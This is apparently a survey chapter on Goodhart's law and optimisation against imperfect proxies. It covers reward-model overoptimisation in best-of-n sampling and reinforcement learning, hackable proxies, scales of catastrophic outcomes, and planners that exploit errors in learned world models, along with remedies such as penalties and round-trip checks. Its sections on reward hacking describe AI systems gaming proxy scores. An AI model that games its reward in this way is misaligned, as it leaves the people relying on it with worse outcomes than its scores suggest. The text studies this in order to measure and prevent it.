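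El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several such cases, assuming that the error is independent of the true utility. With normal distributions, the correlation between score and true utility among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. The result is much worse if true utility lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. In that case, as selection gets stricter, the true utility of the selected options first rises, then falls back to what it would be with no selection.

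On the way down, the correlation among the top options turns negative. For a power law whose density falls as *x* to the power −*β*, the average score of the options that have true utility *g* and pass a high threshold *m* is

$$m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

With *m* = 10 and *β* = 4, options that pass the threshold score 15 on average if their true utility is 0 and 14.5 if it is 1. The worse options need larger errors to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more it overshoots on average.

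El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this to derive a rough limit on selectivity. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and true utility, choosing more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from the case with bounded utility and thick-tailed errors, and don't apply everywhere. In another of their examples, where true utility also had a power-law tail, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million options.

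They also simulated a recommender system whose suggestions slowly shift what a user says she wants. The proxy score differed from the true score only in its estimate of how strong this habit-forming effect was. Across 100,000 possible settings of the algorithm, the two scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

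Independence is a convenient assumption and often a false one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped it. If *G* and *ξ* are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the average true utility of options scoring above a high threshold *m* is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, expected true utility is two thirds of *m* if the errors are independent. A covariance of 0.5 lowers it to 0.6*m*, and a covariance of −0.5 raises it to *m*. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because true utility keeps rising without limit. They require true utility to vary more than the error. Without that condition, picking high scores can pick bad options even when nothing has a heavy tail. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the formula gives −0.25*m*.

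The paper's second case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest for the worst options. True utility has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. If the error were independent of true utility, extreme selection would bring true utility back to its average, but here it drives true utility to 0. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the selected options are worth about 0.01 if the power-law exponent is 3, and only about 0.001 if it is 4, even though the tail is then lighter. The result therefore depends on which options have the big errors as well as on how heavy the tail is. The example is artificial, but it is easy to imagine the same pattern in a robot whose forecasts are least reliable for the routes that go most badly wrong.

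### Reward models and best-of-n sampling

Language models are a good place to measure this effect. Developers commonly train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score new answers. In best-of-*n* sampling, a simple form of planning, the language model writes *n* answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Developers can also train the language model further by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward.

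Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its judgements as the truth and called it the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against a small model and checked them with the gold-standard model.

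The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* for its square root, the gold scores fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

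where *α* and *β* are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. With made-up constants *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, it runs like this:

| Answers sampled, *n* | Distance, *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it held. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so their scores stayed reliable under more optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

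The fall can't come from the optimiser's curse alone. If the error is independent and normal, true score rises with proxy score at the rate *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²), the same fraction as in the Bayesian correction, and never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which the answers drift away from anything the reward model saw in training. They did not expect to see the adversarial mechanism, because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. Their experiment's design also could not capture the difference between the labels people give and what they want.

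To test whether the errors of reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for extreme scores and found tails that looked light. This is good news for the common practice of subtracting a penalty for KL divergence during training. They proved that if errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can raise true utility as high as one likes. If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model, even with the penalty. Light tails are compatible with the fall that Gao and colleagues saw if the error grows as answers become stranger, rather than being independent of true utility.

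*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern when it tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers can be marked right or wrong without a gold model. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. The paper's method, called caution, scores answers pessimistically when they are unlike those familiar to the scorer, and with it accuracy kept improving as samples were added. School mathematics is an easy test for the method, though, because correct solutions seldom look very strange.

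*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n leads to reward hacking once *n* is large. It studies a softer version that picks one of the *n* answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. Developers can then adjust how strongly the choice favours the highest-scoring answer, as well as *n*. With either version, they still have to find the setting where the true quality of the answers peaks, and the proxy score doesn't show where that is.

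### When a proxy counts as hackable

Ideally, a proxy would be safe however hard an agent optimises it. Skalse and colleagues asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy *hackable* if some policy has a higher proxy score than another but a lower true utility.

The paper's example is also a cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, it is unhackable, because the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the rooms the proxy counts.

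But this holds only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can choose at random, one policy might clean only the attic, on 60% of days, while another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner would score the second higher, 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, some change of policy will raise the proxy score while lowering the true utility, except in two uninteresting cases: the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true utility does, or one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums have different weights, and are not just rescaled versions of each other, some small change in behaviour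 raises one and lowers the other. Allowing random policies lets the agent make any such small change. Considering only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy doesn't solve the problem, because small changes are still possible among them.

Interesting unhackable proxies exist for a finite list of policies, provided the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. If they do, any reward ranks the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as all equal. Skalse and colleagues stated the result slightly too generally, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by adding this condition.

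The near-impossibility result shows only that the proxy and the true reward disagree somewhere among the policies. An optimiser may not find that disagreement, and the harm may be small if it does. The definition even counts harmless disagreements, such as when a dishwashing robot's proxy gives no credit to a policy that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is arguably too strict, yet they conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem does rule out a proof of safety based only on the proxy, without regard to how the agent searches.

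In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that designers pick a proxy to suit some ordinary behaviour, which they call the base policy. Their definition, which Liu and colleagues built on, therefore requires only a positive correlation *r* between proxy and true reward under that policy. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this test, the cars that stopped on the highway ramp were reward hacking, because human drivers almost never stop there and have shorter commutes.

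The definition comes with a guarantee. Count gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where *χ*² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. The new policy must do nothing that the base policy never does.

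Suppose that *r* is 0.9 and proxy scores under the base policy are normal. A policy restricted to the top-scoring tenth of the base policy's behaviour has a proxy gain of 1.76 and a *χ*² of 9, which guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.5. If the policy is restricted to the top hundredth, the proxy gain rises to 2.67 and *χ*² to 99, but the lower bound on the true gain falls to −1.9, so it no longer rules out a loss. As with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's limits, even a high correlation justifies only modest selection.

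As a remedy, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract the square-root term during training. In an insulin-dosing simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered this to −599 thousand, while optimising it with the penalty raised it to −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward. The penalty also prevented hacking in the pandemic simulation, but the result of −10.7 was only slightly better than the base policy's −12.3 and well below the −2.7 from training on the true reward. These results use the best of several penalty weights, which a designer couldn't identify without measuring the true reward.

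### How bad is catastrophic?

Neither definition separates a scratched table from a ruined office. Skalse and colleagues' definition counts any reversal of ranking, and Laidlaw and colleagues' counts any shortfall against a base policy that may itself be very good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two fixed points. The *baseline value*, *V*∅, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value*, *V*⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, drawn from the simplest probability distribution available. Performance *V* is *η*-catastrophic if

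$$V \leq \eta\, V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta)\, V^{\varnothing}$$

for some *η* between 0 and 1. If the office is worth 100 without the robot and 0 with its contents arranged at random, a broken vase that costs 1 point is 0.01-catastrophic, and losing half of what makes the office useful is 0.5-catastrophic.

Their main example is the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks. A very short program can describe a world filled with random blocks, or with only air, and turning the game into such a world would destroy everything the players have built. That outcome is still far better than the worst case, which for a player who fears spiders might be a city of giant spiders. Marklund and colleagues want the scale to fit the usual worry about AI, that an agent will destroy what people value as a by-product rather than out of malice. They had earlier tried using a supremely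 competent agent with an arbitrary goal as the lower fixed point, but gave that up because its value depends on what such an agent would manage to do, which is hard to know. The new fixed point depends on what counts as simple in a given programming language, and they argue only informally that all the common languages agree.

In the bounded case of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results on heavy tails, extreme selection leaves the planner with an option no better than a random one. How bad that is depends on the available options. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent pressing random buttons in Minecraft would hardly affect the world, so its performance would be only slightly below the baseline. Much the same is true of the cleaning robot if it chooses among ordinary routes. But if an agent can bring about almost any arrangement of the world, a random option is a random arrangement, and its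 value is close to the orthogonal value.

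## Planners that exploit errors in their world model

A planner with the right goal can still choose a bad plan because its forecast is wrong. Suppose the cleaning robot has to return to its charger, and its planner scores each route by how far from the charger it predicts the robot will end up. The world model learned from recorded drives, none of which went near the office's glass partition, and it wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through the glass. If the charger is on the other side, the route through the glass scores best, so the planner chooses it and the robot gets stuck against the partition.

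*Model exploitation* means finding plans that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a survey, describes planners that assign high value to sequences of events that would never succeed in reality. The optimiser's curse is closely related, but chance errors are enough to cause it. A learned model can be wrong about the same plan in the same way every time, so a long search can converge on that plan.

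### The cross-entropy method

Many planners that use learned models search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works as follows:

1. For each action in the plan, start with a bell curve that covers a wide range of values.
2. Draw a few hundred action sequences at random from these curves.
3. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads, and give it a cost, such as the distance between the predicted end and the goal.
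4. Keep the sequences with the lowest cost, typically about a tenth of them.
5. Refit the curves to the mean and spread of the sequences that remain.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the mean of the final curves as the plan.

With 300 sequences per round and 30 rounds, the planner compares 9,000 forecasts to produce one plan. The curves usually narrow from round to round, so the late candidates resemble each other and their predicted scores differ only slightly. A small error in the model can then determine which ones the planner keeps.

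### How small errors compound

A world model usually predicts one step at a time, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. An error in the first step therefore carries over into the second, where the model adds a new error. How fast the total error grows depends on whether the model's dynamics increase or reduce differences between states. A small error in a robot's angle of approach can become a large error in its position after it bounces off a table leg, whereas sliding along a wall into a corner reduces errors because different starting points lead to the same place.

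Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the accuracy of a long forecast depends on both the one-step error and the model's Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If each step adds an error of at most *ε*, the error after *H* steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

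for *L* other than 1, and *εH* when *L* is 1. With a one-step error of 1 centimetre, the limits are:

| Steps ahead | *L* = 0.8 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 10 | 4.5 cm | 10 cm | 26 cm |
| 20 | 4.9 cm | 20 cm | 187 cm |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth and warns that long forecasts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the dynamics shrink them. These are worst cases, and error growth varies between real models. *HaM-World* (2026) compared two models on a simulated task called Finger. Between three steps and twenty, the first model's squared error rose from 0.72 to 11.55, while the second's rose only from 3.48 to 3.90. A test at three steps would therefore have favored the first model, even though the second was more accurate at twenty.

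### Errors outside the training data

Developers usually judge a world model by its average error on recorded data that they held back from training. A planner, however, compares plans that nobody has recorded. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, worked out which errors matter to it. Let *D*(*u*) be the true cost of plan *u* and *D̂*(*u*) its predicted cost. If *û* is the plan with the lowest predicted cost and *u*\* the one with the lowest true cost, then

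$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \;\leq\; 2\,\max_u \left|\hat D(u) - D(u)\right|$$

The planner's choice falls short of the best plan it considers by at most twice the largest error it makes in predicting their utilities. This is because the chosen plan's predicted utility is at least as high as the best plan's, and each of these two predictions is off by at most the largest error.

Suppose the route through the office door ends half a metre from the charger, and the model predicts this correctly. The model predicts that the route through the glass ends 0.1 metres away, but it leaves the robot 4 metres away. The largest error is 3.9 metres, so the loss can be at most twice that, or 7.8 metres. The robot actually loses 3.5 metres by choosing the glass over the door. The average error over recorded drives can't reveal this problem, because none of those drives touched the glass. Even a model with no error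 on the recordings could be wrong by any amount on that route.

Overestimating a plan's cost is usually harmless. If the model had predicted that the glass route would end 10 metres away, the planner would have ignored it and lost nothing. The exception is an overestimate of the best plan's cost, which can make the planner pass over a good route. You et al. conclude that only underestimates do harm, but their own inequality includes this exception. In their experiments, success rates differed by fourteen percentage points between models trained from different random starting points, and the usual measure, one-step error, did not predict which models would do well.

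### When a longer search makes plans worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a search ends in a plan that exploits errors in the world model. The title refers to images optimised to fool a classifier, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that it labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. The paper calls a plan *genuine* if carrying it out reaches the goal, and *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but carrying it out does not.

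Researchers tested three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, which predict compact encodings of camera images. They carried out the current plan in a simulator after every round of search, rather than looking only at the final plan. In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door into another room. The success rate of the cross-entropy method (CEM) on 148 Wall problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after the standard 30 and to 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost, which the search tries to minimize, fell throughout.

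The final plan failed on 52% of the Wall problems that an earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues call this share the *adversarial rate* and measured it for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some combinations used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), another sampling method, which weights candidates by their scores when it refits.

| Task | Planner | World model | Lost by the final plan, out of those solved in some round | Adversarial rate |
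|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
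| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The rate somewhat overstates the damage, because it counts a problem as lost if any earlier plan happened to solve it. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, CEM solved 76% of the problems in at least one round, but no more than 68% in any single round and 64% in the last. But in all 61 problems on Wall and all 21 on Cube where Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier success, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. The search had therefore replaced a working plan with one that was better only according to the model's predictions.

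To see how this happens, the researchers carried out 50 candidate plans from a single round on Wall. At round 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans was also a difference in true cost. By round 20 this had fallen to 44%, so the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

The large effect on Wall comes from an unusual fault in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimates how far an action changes the agent's position, and plans with oversized actions look good. Retraining on corrected positions cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Wall is therefore a poor guide to how bad exploitation is in general. It does show that developers can easily miss a serious fault, because the model's error on held-out data looked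 normal.

### Why the model's own predictions don't reveal a bad plan

Tian and colleagues tested several scores that could be used to reject plans whose predicted futures look suspicious, and none reliably separated failing plans from successful ones. They measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The result for predicted cost was 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example came out slightly below 0.5, and the best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

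These scores fail because the planner has already selected for predicted success, so the forecasts for adversarial and genuine plans both end in a realistic scene with the goal achieved. Checking the actions helps a little on Wall, where many bad plans use actions larger than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the range in that data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, the bad plans combine ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicts incorrectly.

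Tian and colleagues' own remedy, the *round-trip check*, compares the plan with its forecast. They train a small network on real data to look at two successive states and work out what the agent did between them. The planner then applies this network to the predicted states. If the plan calls for a total movement of 10 units but the predicted states look like the result of 4, the forecast doesn't match the plan, and the planner adds a penalty to the cost:

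$$\text{cost}(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t} \left\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \right\|^2$$

Here *ĉ* is the predicted cost, *ẑ* the predicted states, *g* the small network, *H* the number of predicted steps and *λ* the weight of the penalty. Each predicted step covers a block of five actions, and *s*(*a*) is their sum. The check uses the sum because many different blocks lead from one state to the same next state. For example, moving left then right ends in the same place as moving right then left, so no network could recover the order from the two states.

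| Task | CEM, one plan | With the check | CEM, replanning | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and it added 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time, respectively. The check can work without reliably identifying adversarial plans, as long as it penalises them more than genuine plans, by enough to cancel the model's error in ranking them higher.

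The check doesn't always help much, and it can hurt. On Reacher, where turning forces on an arm's joints don't simply add up, it raised success only from 0.37 to 0.41. It lowered success in five of the six combinations that had worked well without it, so Tian and colleagues advise measuring the adversarial rate before using it. When they doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The check is itself a learned model, so a long enough search can probably find its errors too.

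### Penalties for uncertainty

An older remedy estimates where the world model is unreliable and makes plans that go there less attractive. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied it to agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't gather more. MOPO trains a policy inside the world model and replaces the reward *r* for each action *a* in state *s* with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

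where *u* estimates the model's error and *λ* sets the price of uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts 8 units of dust from a familiar corridor, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 12 from a storeroom the robot has never entered, with an uncertainty of 3. With *λ* = 2 the corridor wins by 7.8 to 6. With *λ* = 1 the storeroom wins by 9 to 7.9.

If *u* is never smaller than the model's true error and *λ* is large enough, the penalised score never exceeds what the policy will really earn. Yu and colleagues also proved that the best policy under this score does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. In practice, nobody has such a *u*, so MOPO estimates one with an *ensemble*, several models fitted separately to the same data. Each model predicts a range of outcomes, and *u* is the widest spread that any of them predicts. Other methods use the disagreement between the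 models' average predictions. Both methods require training and running several models, and neither guarantees that *u* is at least as large as the true error.

MOPO beat the same method without the penalty on 11 of 12 standard test sets. On the twelfth, it scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for a policy that only imitated the recordings. Imitation stays in familiar states, so the theorem would rule out such a large gap between MOPO and imitation if *u* bounded the error and training had found the best policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since adapted the penalty for real robots.

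The models in an ensemble can also all make the same mistake. Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors on Wall and reached 0.61, better than plain CEM but well below the round-trip check. The shared training data may explain the shortfall, since models trained on the same wrong position records tend to learn the same errors.

The penalty also discourages good but unfamiliar actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The recorded data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever, even if the second would pay every time. The paper's agent averages over the plausible models, tries the second machine briefly and then keeps playing whichever is better. It loses a little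 reward if the second machine is worse.

Their full method, NEUBAY, roughly matched leading cautious methods across 33 data sets and set new records on 7, with forecasts of 64 to 512 steps. Errors can compound over forecasts this long, but a shorter forecast relies more on its final estimate of all later reward, which is often much too high for unfamiliar actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, this estimate keeps 90% of its weight after 10 steps and 5% after 300. NEUBAY drops the penalty for uncertainty but still has to measure uncertainty, because it cuts off a forecast once the models in its ensemble disagree too much.

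### Short forecasts, familiar actions and replanning

Developers can also limit how far the planner relies on its model. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes training a robot policy inside a world model, using short forecasts and keeping the policy close to its original behaviour. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) narrowed the search by having a trained policy propose eight actions and using the world model to choose among them. This raised success on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks from 65% to 77%.

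Staying close to recorded behaviour rules out better plans that nobody has recorded. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, but the new task also rewarded it for jumping. MOPO scored 4,017, more than twice the score of the best recorded run, while methods that kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour scored at most 1,070.

Short forecasts have a different drawback that doesn't depend on errors in the model. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator itself, so every prediction was exact. With five-step forecasts, success still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. The planner picks the plan that ends nearest the target, but an arm may have to move away from an object before grasping it. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis for a model that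 reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of that model, the least accurate did best on the distant goals. A planner may therefore miss distant goals without exploiting errors in its model.

Replanning is the usual safeguard in model-predictive control. It helped in all three of Tian and colleagues' main tasks, although on Wall the standard replanning procedure also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. In Alrasheed and colleagues' tests with distant goals, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30%, whereas forecasting all the way to the goal raised it to 47%. Replanning also multiplies computing time, and it can't undo a first step that breaks a vase. If the new search makes the same mistake, the robot at the glass partition will choose the glass again.

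### Retraining the model

If a planner keeps finding errors in its world model, developers could carry out its plans, record what happens and train the model on the results. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tested this with a planner that repeatedly adjusts one action sequence in the direction that lowers the predicted cost, instead of sampling sequences. A simulator supplied the true results.

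The retraining helped much less than expected. Success stayed at 76% on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and at 80% on Wall. It rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze, a navigation task. The method also needs a simulator, which most real tasks lack. Without one, the robot has to carry out the bad plans in the real world.

A second method worked better and needed no simulator. For each recorded step, Parthasarathy and colleagues found the small change to the state or action that most increased the model's error, then trained the model to predict the original next state from the changed input. This raised success to 92% on PushT, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze. The training adds no new facts about the world, but Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that it helps by smoothing the objective their planner minimizes, which otherwise has many small dips where the planner gets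 stuck. The benefit may be smaller with CEM, which doesn't use gradients.

Newer work changes what the world model learns from. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to compare recorded actions with alternatives, and finds smaller real planning errors across its test environments. *WoVR+* (2026) describes robot-training systems that alternate between improving the policy and refining the world model, so that the model is updated as the behaviour it has to predict changes.

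### Searches that did not exploit the model more

A long search with a learned model doesn't always produce bad plans, as the six sound combinations in Tian and colleagues' experiments show. On PushT and PointMaze with DINO-WM, CEM still solved every problem it had solved earlier.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for exploitation of model errors by a planner. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching any hazard, using a world model learned only from recordings. The planner sampled a plan with MPPI, then refined it by repeatedly replacing the model with a simpler approximation near the current plan and solving the simpler problem exactly. Because this refinement follows the model's slopes, it might be expected to find more of the model's errors than random sampling does.

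Younger compared the return each plan predicted with the return the robot actually received. All the planners overestimated it, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The combined planner's overestimate was within the range of the pure samplers' at 10 and 20 steps and only 0.02 above it at 30, a difference that chance could explain. Younger found no evidence that the combined planner exploited the model more than the pure samplers did, and attributed the overestimation across all the planners to the way the model had learned to estimate later reward.

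The comparison can't rule out that some planners exploited the model, because all of them searched it hard. The tasks were also simple, with only two numbers to choose at each step. Giving the samplers 128 times as many candidates had mixed results. On the easier task, MPPI's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, but CEM's fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and the share of CEM's episodes that hit a hazard rose from 18% to 26%. On the harder task, both samplers' returns rose with little change in safety.

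The model's forecasts of danger in Younger's experiments were more useful than the warning scores in the experiments by Tian and colleagues. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's collisions followed a plan the model had marked as unsafe. The planners were trying to avoid such plans, so they usually chose one only when the search had found nothing better. A forecast of failure is therefore a useful warning even when a forecast of success is unreliable, because the search selects for forecasts of success.

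## Forecasts that experience does not correct

A robot that drives into a glass partition can record the collision and retrain its world model. But some forecasts stay wrong however much data the agent records, sometimes because that kind of data can't reveal the mistake, and sometimes because the mistake itself stops the agent from collecting data that would.

### Seeing an action and taking it

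Suppose the cleaning robot has a strong fluid and a mild one, and it learns which one works from records of what the human staff did. Half of all rooms are very dirty. The staff used the strong fluid in 80% of the very dirty rooms and 20% of the others, and the mild fluid in the rest.

| Fluid | Success in very dirty rooms | Success in other rooms | Success in the records | Success if used in every room |
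|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 95% | 67% | 77.5% |
| Mild | 40% | 90% | 80% | 65% |

The strong fluid is better in both kinds of room, but it looks worse in the records because the staff mostly used it on the hard cases. A robot that relies on the records picks the mild fluid. More records from the same staff would make the two misleading figures more precise without correcting them.

The dirtiness of the room is a *confounder*, something that affects both the choice of action and its result. The records give the chance that the strong fluid worked when the staff chose it. The robot needs the chance that it would work if the robot used it regardless of the room, which statisticians write with the operator "do". If the records say how dirty each room was, the robot can calculate this as

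$$P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

where *θ* is the kind of room. For the strong fluid the sum is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%. If nobody recorded the dirtiness, the robot can choose fluids at random for a while, so that its choice no longer depends on the room.

The robot's own results might also expose the error. If it used the mild fluid everywhere, its running average for that fluid would fall from 80% towards 65%. Once the average dropped below the 67% on record for the strong fluid, the robot would switch. But this depends on luck in how the staff had assigned the fluids. If they had used the strong fluid in 90% of the very dirty rooms and 10% of the others, its recorded success rate would be 63.5%. The robot would still get 65% from the mild fluid, so it would keep using it and never discover the error.

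An agent can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies models that learn to predict the next item in a recorded sequence of actions and observations. A developer can turn such a model into an agent by letting it produce the next action itself. The paper treats the agent's errors as a separate problem from those caused by confounded observations, but both come from confusing seeing an action with taking it.

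In the simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so in the data every opened box contains the prize. The model then picks a box at random, without information about where the prize is. It treats its own pick as if the expert had made it, and so assigns probability one to the prize being inside, when the correct probability is still one half.

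A second example has five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the agent treats its own choice of a machine as if the expert had made it, each choice multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so they double even when the agent loses. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, such an agent settled on a wrong machine. In one of those two, it played the same wrong machine 19 times and won 5 times. When the agent learned only from the payouts, it chose the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds of every run.

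Ordinary planners don't have this problem, because they treat the action as an input to the world model rather than an event the model has to explain. For sequence models, Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*. During training, the model takes its own action, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then shows what he would have done at that point. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. This requires an expert to be available throughout training. They describe the problem as open when there are only recorded demonstrations, and more recordings don't solve it because the hidden facts are missing from all of them. However, the errors matter little when the agent's observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

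### Alternatives that the agent never tries

The robot that sticks with the mild fluid underestimates how well the strong one would work, and it never tests that forecast. In model exploitation, the forecast is too high instead, and the agent discovers the error when its plan fails. A forecast that is too low can go uncorrected forever, even in an ideal reasoner.

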